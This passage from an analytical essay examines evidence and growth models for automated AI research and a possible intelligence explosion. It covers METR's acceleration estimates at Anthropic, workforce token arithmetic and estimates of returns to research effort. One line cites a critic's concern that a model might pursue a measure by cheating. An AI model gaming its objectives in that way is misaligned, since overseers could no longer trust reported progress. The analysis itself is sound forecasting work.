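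Favaro and Clark argue that AI's judgement is improving too. They found 129 moments in Anthropic's records when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's or the researcher's next step was better. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and its successor won 64% in April 2026.

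Favaro and Clark acknowledge that the comparison favours the AI, because they picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. They repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models did better only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of the first and 20% of the second would beat the researcher 42% of the time. That would be impressive, but it wouldn't justify letting the model run the project. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than either score.

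The paper's most striking example is a complete research project in which Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, with computing costs of about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

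Favaro and Clark reply that choosing problems brilliantly may matter less than people suppose, because ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If setting direction is only a few per cent of the work, a person who hands over the rest can direct many more projects. This is plausible, but it makes setting direction well more important. Anthropic's staff already produce more ideas than the company can pursue, and its engineers write code faster than their colleagues can review it.

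The same disagreement appears in a public exchange from November 2026. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, answered readers' criticisms of his earlier essay on the subject. One reader, who uses AI at work every day, had seen nothing like the progress the essay described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot edit his videos. He argued that AI research is an exception because so much of it has measurable goals. Progress in that narrow field would then improve AI at everything else, and a single year could bring as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

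Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that somebody first has to turn a vague aim into a measure that a model can pursue without cheating, which Wu called "most of the game". Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Another could be how quickly an AI system masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had funded, which found that better data explains more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs do. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other subject.

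Patel is persuasive about pretraining, but his favourite measure, pretraining loss, leaves out a large part of modern AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Every system in METR's November trial also failed to design a good test of AI ability, which Wu says is the hard part. AI may therefore automate the work of improving on existing measures well before it can invent new ones. How much that would slow research depends on how often researchers need a new measure, and nobody has good data on that.

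### From more code to faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the increase does imply about productivity (METR, 2026).

Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half on other work, such as reading results and planning experiments. If each project needs fixed amounts of both, even instant coding would at most double the number of projects finished and the amount of code written. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that people are using more code per project than before. Kwa found two kinds of explanation that fit. Coding may have become at least 23 times as fast, while the extra code adds little. Or coding may have sped up less, but the extra code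 was valuable enough that people shifted their time towards producing it. These are Kwa's own conclusions, and others at METR disagree with the assumptions behind them.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, on the same kinds of project. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower. METR reviewed a different staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that it offered little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

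A controlled experiment would be better, but AI has made such experiments harder to run. METR had been measuring how long software developers take to finish tasks with and without AI. In February 2026, it said that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. Some of the remaining developers ran several AI agents at once, so METR could no longer tell how long each task took. METR believed that AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

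Even a reliable productivity figure would not show how fast AI is progressing, because progress also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time to run. Anthropic estimated in spring 2026 that AI would have to boost its staff about ten times as much as it then did to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that progress would double once AI made the staff work about five times as fast. It also cites a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that implies a factor of about eight. Anthropic's staff were reporting a factor of four, which is close to Redwood's threshold for a doubling but far below Anthropic's.

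### Whether progress has sped up

AI progress can accelerate for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of AI capabilities, found that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. AI was writing very little of AI companies' code then.

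The most direct evidence of an AI-driven speed-up appeared five weeks after the paper, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team studied the company for eleven weeks. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, data on staffing and computing power, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

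The "before" period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Most of that period falls after the acceleration that Epoch AI found, so if the two indices are comparable, the new doubling comes on top of the earlier one.

METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 without AI's help. The obvious alternative explanation is that companies have more revenue to spend on computing power. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. However, METR was confident that faster growth in training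 compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It thought that other factors had probably mattered more than AI in late 2025.

The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the tests, and that it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI is improving fastest. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers must therefore take part of the conclusion on trust, although METR was free to publish its overall view of the risk.

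People disagree about acceleration partly because they can see different models. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress was steady except for a single jump in the spring of 2026. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that harder to believe. Of the twenty interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half had expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves.

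### How far away the threshold is

A doubled pace at one company is a much smaller speedup than the one the authors have in mind, which would compress years of progress into months. Chan and colleagues still think that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" the trigger point, a threshold for self-sustaining acceleration that they take from Cunningham and colleagues.

The growth equation in the paper's supplement can be adapted to show why such a threshold exists. In that equation, software quality grows faster with more research labour and more slowly as new ideas become harder to find. Under full automation, software that is 1% better supplies 1% more research labour. While people still do some of the work, it supplies less, say *s*%. With the paper's average values for the two effects, 1.40 for labour and 1.01 for difficulty, each improvement speeds up the next only if 1.40 ×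 *s* is greater than 1.01, so *s* must be above about 0.72.

This simplifies Cunningham and colleagues' analysis, which covers more than these two forces. Suppose that an AI tool made every researcher four times as productive and then never improved. Progress would speed up at first, but *s* would be zero, and progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find. The threshold depends on how much *additional* research each improvement in AI makes possible. Neither the share of code that AI writes nor a survey of staff productivity at a single moment measures this.

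Most of the data needed to measure the automation of AI research are private. Chan and colleagues write that better estimates require knowing how companies divide their research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that do research. Without that information, "likely approaching" is an informed guess about the trend.

Other thresholds that have since entered the debate are easy to confuse with this one. Anthropic's safety policy sets one for a dramatic acceleration of progress, and Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as concluding that the company seems to have crossed it already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.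 A company can cross either threshold through a large gain that later fades.

METR's finding of a doubled pace still makes the guess in the paper more credible than it was in September. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck to another over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the research is almost fully automated by the end of that year. The extrapolation extends a trend based on only a few months of data, and the measure it uses could stop rising once the remaining tasks require judgement.

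The doubling also does not show that the process could sustain itself, because Anthropic was adding computing power throughout the period that METR studied. Even if faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, we don't know how much of the underlying pace depends on compute continuing to grow. Testing this would require holding the chips and staff constant and seeing whether each new model still arrived sooner than the last, and no frontier company has a commercial reason to run that experiment.

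## How AI researchers would build better AI researchers

Premise 2 is that AI systems would form a research workforce far larger than today's, and that this workforce's own work would make it grow.

### The two-part loop

Chan and colleagues divide the mechanism into two parts. First, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which is the number of human researchers it would take to match their output. That workforce then improves the AI software, and the better software enlarges the workforce again.

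Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so the chips used for training can run many copies of the finished model. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that a company with enough chips to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. It expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

Forethought illustrates the loop with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the compute the researcher needs. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers, which together write two papers a month. Whether the next doubling comes sooner depends on how many papers it requires, and so on how quickly the returns to research diminish.

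If training becomes more efficient, a developer can also use the savings to train a stronger model instead of a cheaper one. Forethought considers this more important, because most of AI's recent economic value has come from new abilities rather than lower costs for existing ones.

Earlier technologies had feedback loops too. Better computer chips, for example, run better software for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think the AI loop may be different because AI would replace a growing share of the human labour. Suppose engineers need twenty weeks to design a chip and spend two of them waiting for simulations. A computer twice as fast saves them one week. If AI systems did eighteen of the twenty weeks' work, making them twice as fast would save nine.

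AI does not yet do very much of the work in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of its agents' output. It also reports that humans intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

### How large the workforce might be

Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The calculation uses tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, which average about three-quarters of a word. OpenAI alone can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, or ten trillion. The authors assume that one day of a researcher's work takes an AI system about 500,000 tokens, so:

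10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10<sup>5</sup>) tokens per researcher-day = 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> researchers

That is 20 million. The paper allows for ten times fewer or more tokens per researcher-day, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The paper's method comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI estimated the supply of tokens both from the number of chips OpenAI uses to run models and from the number of messages ChatGPT sends. Both estimates were in the tens of trillions a day, so this half of the calculation is fairly reliable.

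The other half of the calculation, the number of tokens in a human workday, is much weaker. Epoch AI gets 240,000 tokens from the speed of human thought, but 800,000 to 8 million from the tokens GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks. It also mentions an older method that divides a company's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's and gives only about 100,000 workers.

The figure of 20 million also depends on three assumptions, one of which is that expert-level AI systems would cost no more to run than today's. Forethought warns that the first systems to automate AI research might have to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

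Another assumption is that the developer uses all its inference compute for research. OpenAI, for example, would have to switch off ChatGPT. A company that expected an intelligence explosion might accept losing much of its revenue, but probably not all its customers.

The last assumption is that models can do a day of expert work in 500,000 tokens. That figure comes from a benchmark that METR first published in November 2024. It is the average number of tokens that models generated in attempts lasting up to eight hours, whether or not they achieved as much as an expert would in a day. Forethought notes that people tended to do better than AI on such tasks when both had more time, so a full day of expert work would probably have taken the models more tokens, if they could do it at all.

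| Tokens per researcher-day | All inference compute used for research | One-tenth used for research |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 million | 20 million |
| 500,000 | 20 million | 2 million |
| 5 million | 2 million | 200,000 |
| 50 million | 200,000 | 20,000 |

In the last row, which is outside the authors' range, a day's work takes a hundred times as many tokens as they assume. The workforce falls to 200,000, or to 20,000 if the company keeps nine-tenths of its inference compute for customers. Even 20,000 is more than the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counted across all the frontier companies, many of whom are not researchers.

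A large software project from 2026 offers a check on the token figure. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the engineer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into the programming language Rust in eleven days. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, thinks a small team of engineers would have needed a year. According to Willison (2026), the Claude agents read about 78 billion tokens and wrote 690 million, at an estimated cost of $165,000.

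If a "small team" means four people working 250 days each, the project replaced 1,000 days of human work. The agents therefore wrote about 690,000 tokens for each day of human work they replaced, which is close to the paper's assumption. They also read about 78 million tokens for each of those days. Reading uses compute too, though much less per token when the system has stored the text from an earlier step.

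Cost is a rough way to combine the two. At the price Epoch AI gives for GPT-5, $10 per million tokens written, the paper's 500,000 tokens would cost $5. The translation cost $165 per day of human work, or 33 times as much. If the price reflects the compute used, OpenAI's chips could support about 600,000 such workers instead of 20 million. The true number may be higher because prices include profit. But it may be lower for research, which involves many dead ends and is far less mechanical than translating a program that already has a million automatic checks.

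OpenAI's use of agents in research is growing quickly. Its *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that median token use in the company's research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, with over $7,000 at the 90th percentile. These figures don't measure how many people the agents could replace, because an agent that runs for eight hours may do three days of a person's work or none.

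"Millions" is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many AI workers the chips could support once expert-level AI takes little compute to run, but on the first day of full automation there might be only hundreds of thousands or fewer.

### Growing a hundredfold on the same chips

A small starting workforce would matter less if it could grow quickly. Chan and colleagues claim that, under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would make the workforce a hundred times larger within "months or years". They base this on estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance, such as GPT-4's score on a mathematics test, has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year.

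If prices fall 9-fold a year, a hundredfold fall takes about two years and one month. At 900-fold a year, it takes about eight months. The paper acknowledges that some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, which would not let a fixed stock of chips run a larger AI workforce. Lower profit margins may also explain some of it. Forethought tried to allow for these factors and estimated that efficiency doubles about every six months. At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes three years and four months.

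All these figures describe the cost of matching an old level of performance. A developer would want its best model to do the research, and the best model often costs more to run than the one before. The number of AI researchers might then grow much less than a hundredfold, although each would be more capable.

Even if the first estimate of 20 million is a hundred times too high, the claim implies that steady efficiency gains would close the gap in eight months to a little over three years. That delay would help a government trying to prepare, but it would not stop the loop.

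To show how large a hundredfold expansion is, Chan and colleagues say that the population of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. They cite the 2020 journal version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, but the study's 2017 working paper does not support the comparison. In the working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that US research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or by 4.3% a year. At that rate, a hundredfold rise would take about 107 years. They measured spending on research and other intellectual property, adjusted for the wages of skilled workers, rather than the number of researchers. The corrected comparison makes the projected growth of the AI workforce look even faster.

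### Whether more researchers would help as much as fewer would hurt

A larger workforce speeds up progress only if the extra researchers have something useful to do. Chan and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that they would. If there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed, AI progress would probably slow dramatically, so a large increase in their number or speed could greatly accelerate it.

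Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* develops the idea with three imaginary companies that have the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future frontier developer with 4,000 research staff. SlowCorp has 800, none better than today's median, and a fiftieth as much time to work as NormalCorp. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers, all world-class and fifty times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would make progress at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp about twenty times as fast as NormalCorp.

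The argument can hold even if adding staff speeds up progress less than cutting staff slows it down. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that extra staff become less useful as a company grows. In their example, cutting the workforce to a fifth slows progress about threefold, but speeding it up by the same factor takes fifty times the original workforce.

A harder problem is that something other than labour may limit research. As Greenblatt and Lifland note, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would harvest much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water would hardly help without more land. In AI research, compute for experiments could be the limiting factor, as land is for the farmer.

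Hinton and Bengio also address the objection that limited compute would prevent faster AI researchers from achieving much more. Researchers' compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and the additional compute has remained useful, so the field does not seem to need a precise balance between labour and compute. They also imagine aliens who work fifty times slower than humans but have the same chips. These aliens might suspect that faster researchers would achieve little, but human progress would prove them wrong. There is no particular reason to think that human researchers happen to work at the speed beyond which more speed is useless.

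This is a good argument against assuming a ceiling just above today's level, but it can't show how far away the ceiling is. Compute also grew gradually, which gave researchers time to invent methods that made use of it. A company that suddenly lost nine-tenths of its staff would suffer partly because its methods were designed for a larger team. Adding staff would not bring a gain to match that part of the loss and, like added compute, might require new methods before it helped much.

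The phrase "fewer or slower" also combines two changes with different effects. If one experiment depends on the result of another, adding a tenth researcher may not help, but a researcher who thinks ten times as fast can plan the second experiment sooner. AI could provide both more researchers and faster ones. The argument for a large speed-up is stronger when it relies on faster researchers, because they don't get in each other's way.

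### Duplicated work and shared blind spots

Unlike a second identical car factory, a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discoveries as the first. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models neglect the limits this puts on a very large workforce. In these models, each extra researcher contributes less than the last, but enough researchers could still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell notes that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence.

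The number of researchers a project can use depends on its tools for dividing the work and combining the results. If those tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may take longer, or progress may settle at a faster but steady pace. Trammell still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, and thinks AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can read each other's experiment logs without years of training.

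About two minutes after the main translation began in Sumner's project, agents working in the same set of files started to interfere with each other's unfinished work. Sumner quickly fixed this by having Claude forbid the commands responsible, then dividing the agents into four groups of sixteen, each with its own copy of the files. The agents could then work in parallel because the program was already divided into 1,448 separate files, but research problems rarely come so conveniently divided.

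Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared two teams of nine Claude agents in the Anthropic experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents that chose their own approaches soon converged on a few, such as having the model train on its own answers. The team whose agents each started with a different research direction improved faster and reached a higher final score.

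Assigning research directions to nine agents was simple, but nobody knows whether a company could find a million directions worth assigning. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents begin to repeat each other's work. He says researchers have barely studied the question.

### Many ordinary researchers or a few exceptional ones

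Even a workforce that never duplicated work might be unable to make the most important discoveries. Chan and colleagues concede that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

Making many attempts helps most when good answers are easy to recognise. If an attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. A company could run them all and keep the one with the best score. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded with several approaches the human researchers had expected to fail, so many attempts can sometimes make up for poor judgement about what to try.

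Making many attempts helps less when nobody can score them quickly. A thousand proposals for a new way to train frontier models are of little use if testing each one takes months and most of the company's chips. Someone has to choose which ones to test, and METR's tests suggest that current AI systems are weakest at this kind of judgement. If one copy of a model overlooks an idea, the other copies probably will too.

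Chan and colleagues say their model may *underestimate* an intelligence explosion because it assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency. A modest gain in ability might be worth more than any number of extra copies of a mediocre researcher. But this also weakens their workforce estimate, because if the first AI systems to automate research are only competent, 20 million of them may achieve far less than 20 million top researchers would.

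Much therefore depends on whether AI systems reach the level of the best human researchers, because a developer could copy an exceptional AI researcher as easily as a mediocre one. Trammell doubts copying alone would be enough, and suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to train AI systems to think more differently from one another than human colleagues do, but today's copies are much more alike.

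## Whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better

If each improvement in AI took more than twice as much work as the last, progress would keep slowing even if the workforce doubled with every improvement. Premise 3 is that this will not happen, at least at first. Whether it holds depends on a ratio that Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, or *r*.

### Ideas get harder to find

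Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more effort. Chan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues that found computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed much more research to keep progressing at the same rate. In the best-known case, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research effort as it had at the start.

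It would be easy to conclude that AI research must slow down too. But the chip figures don't imply this. Over those four decades the density of chips doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of density. If chips had been able to design chips, and twice the density had meant twice as many designers, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. (Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort includes spending on equipment, so extra labour alone would have achieved less.)

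Both sides therefore agree that research has diminishing returns. An intelligence explosion depends on whether the work needed for each improvement grows faster than the workforce that the improvement creates.

In Forethought's example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month, progress speeds up or fizzles out depending on how fast the number of papers needed to double efficiency grows. The first doubling takes two papers, and so two months. In one version, the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the one after that takes eighteen, which four researchers write in four and a half months, so progress fizzles out. In another version, the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the number of papers exactly doubled each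 time, every doubling would take two months.

### The growth model

Chan and colleagues express the same idea in an equation that economists use to study innovation:

*dA/dt* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>

*A* is software quality, *dA/dt* is how fast it improves, and *E* is the effective research workforce. β (beta) and λ (lambda) are constants that researchers have to estimate from data.

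Progress in AI is usually measured in percentages or doublings, so it helps to divide both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = *E*<sup>λ</sup> ÷ *A*<sup>β</sup>

The top of the fraction, λ, measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The bottom, β, measures how much harder research becomes as software improves. If β is 1, the same workforce makes progress half as fast once software is twice as good.

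While people do the research, *E* depends on how many of them companies hire. Under full automation, it depends on the software. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Putting *kA* in place of *E* gives:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

Here *c* is another constant. Each doubling of *A* now multiplies the pace by 2<sup>λ</sup> because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2<sup>β</sup> because research is harder. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is above 1. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down. *r* therefore measures the returns on reinvested intelligence that Yudkowsky asked about.

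The step from *A* to *E* is the least secure. It works well if better software means cheaper copies of the same AI researcher. If better software means a more capable researcher, the step depends on the effective number of researchers still rising in proportion, an assumption the paper calls "potentially questionable". The model also leaves out any shortage of compute or data.

### From the equation to a tenfold pace

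Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025) for three areas of AI research. The ratio *r* is then about 1.39, and λ − β is 0.39.

With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace of progress by 2.64 because the workforce is larger and divides it by 2.01 because research is harder. Progress is then about 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. The authors assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. The next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months.

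For the pace to become ten times as fast, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. The authors round this up to nine doublings and add up the months:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At a tenfold pace, a year of progress at today's rate takes a little over five weeks.

The paper goes no further, but the formula also gives the pace at any point. Each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so the tenth would take twelve days and the twentieth about nineteen hours. Even an endless series of doublings would take a finite time, *T*, of about 19 months. After *t* months, the pace is the starting pace divided by (1 − *t*/*T*). It is twice the starting pace after about nine and a half months, ten times after about 17, and infinite at *T*.

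Chan and colleagues say that such infinities are impossible. One reason, according to Ord, is that growth can become infinite only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord also shows that progress can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any fixed date. The 17-month figure comes from just before the model breaks down, so it depends on the equation still being roughly right that close to the breakdown.

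The period as a whole is also slower than the headline figure suggests. In the 17 months before the pace reaches tenfold, software improves about as much as it would have in 38 months at the old rate. Most of that gain, two years' worth, comes in roughly the last six months. For the first nine months, the acceleration would be hard to tell apart from the doubled pace METR reported at Anthropic before full automation.

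Small changes to λ − β change the timetable a great deal:

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until the pace is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 76% | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 0.2 | 87% | 2 years 7 months | 100,000-fold |
| 0.1 | 93% | 5 years | 10-billion-fold |
| 0 | 100% | never | – |
| −0.1 | 107% | never; the pace halves in about 5 years | – |

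If β is 1.01, a difference of 0.1 corresponds to an *r* of about 1.1, which is above the threshold. But five years is slow for an explosion, and software might reach its physical limits before improving ten-billion-fold. The paper's conclusion therefore requires a much stronger condition than an *r* above 1.

The timetable also depends on λ and β separately, and the λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.64 times as fast, although larger teams usually duplicate more work. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the data cannot determine the two numbers individually and hope that their ratio, *r*, is more reliable. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a λ of 0.6. With that λ and *r* still at 1.39, the difference between λ and β shrinks to 0.17, and the tenfold pace arrives after about three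 years instead of 17 months.

A second oddity is that Chan and colleagues start their calculation at today's pace, as though replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI systems made no immediate difference. Under their own equation, a workforce a thousand times larger would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, and the first doubling would take twelve minutes. They were right to leave out this jump, but a company that had just automated all its research would probably make some immediate gain. The 17 months could therefore be too long for this reason, even if it is too short for others.

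### How Ho and Whitfill estimated *r*

Nobody can yet observe a fully automated AI company, so Ho and Whitfill looked at how human researchers had improved AI software. When progress is steady, the growing workforce must exactly offset the growing difficulty of research, and *r* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software quality doubles 1.4 times while the number of researchers doubles once, *r* is 1.4.

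They measured software quality by training efficiency, and research effort by counting publications on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in OpenAlex, a public database of academic papers. Chan and colleagues describe the measure of research effort as the number of different authors, while Ho and Whitfill describe it as the number of papers. They then used a statistical method to find the range of values for λ, β and *r* that fitted the data.

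The central estimates of *r* for the three areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The paper gives the uncertainty only in a note, as 90% credible intervals. If the model is right, each interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value. Two of the intervals, 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, include values below 1, at which progress would fade. The interval for language models, the most relevant area, is entirely above 1 but still wide, running from 1.069 to 3.212.

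Earlier estimates for related fields also vary widely. Forethought reports Epoch AI's central estimates as 1.4 for image recognition, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, and 0.8 for computer chess. Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition because it is closest to modern AI. Chess has the best data, a long series of program ratings, whereas Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for the three areas in the 2026 paper and had to assume steady progress. Chess is also the only field with a central estimate below 1, although chess programs may be a poor guide to language models.

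Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure closer to what happens inside a frontier company. They estimate that between 2022 and 2025 the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year, while OpenAI's spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort and labour for one-third, total effort rose slightly faster than efficiency, and *r* is about 0.96. Assuming that compute stops growing would lower *r* further. Chan and colleagues do not mention this estimate, which would make their description of the evidence less favourable.

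The OpenAI figures also leave out everything the company learned from others. Ho and Whitfill point out that academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did. Including it would lower the growth in effort and raise *r*. The publication counts miss outside contributions too. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by work on computer vision, and a count of language papers misses the people who invented that technique. Adding every computer vision paper would include many that contributed nothing to language models.

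Because of problems like these, Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and would now learn more from experiments. Some experiments would train models with old and new algorithms and old and new training data, to find out how much of the measured progress came from each. Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if most of it came from better data, although they note that AI systems could also learn to filter and create data. Other experiments would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discovered.

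The experiments would be far from decisive. Testing whether an improvement works in the largest models takes as much compute as training one, which only a few companies can afford. Even perfect measurements would cover only research done by people at roughly today's scale, and the loop of AI improving AI would have to run far outside those conditions.

### Errors in both directions

Chan and colleagues list several reasons why *r* might differ from the estimates. The most important reason it might be lower is that compute grew very quickly during the period the data cover. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, bring large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. As their stocks of chips grew, researchers kept reaching new scales at which nobody had yet looked for improvements, and the estimates attribute all of those discoveries to research effort. In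 a software-driven explosion, the stock of chips would stay the same, so this supply of easy discoveries would run out.

Forethought tries to measure the effect by comparing two estimates of how quickly training efficiency improved in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI held the level of performance fixed, which removes much of the benefit of growing scale, and found a doubling time of 16 months. Forethought therefore multiplies *r* by 9/16. Applied alone to the paper's average *r* of 1.39, this correction would lower it to 0.78.

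But it would be unfair to make only that correction. The estimates leave out most gains from post-training and from the tools that let a model act as an agent, and these have been a large part of recent progress. More capable AI researchers may also be worth more than a proportionate number of extra copies. Forethought makes all of these adjustments in turn, starting with the figure for image recognition:

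| Adjustment | Median estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Higher ability is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Post-training also improves AI | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer reach new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

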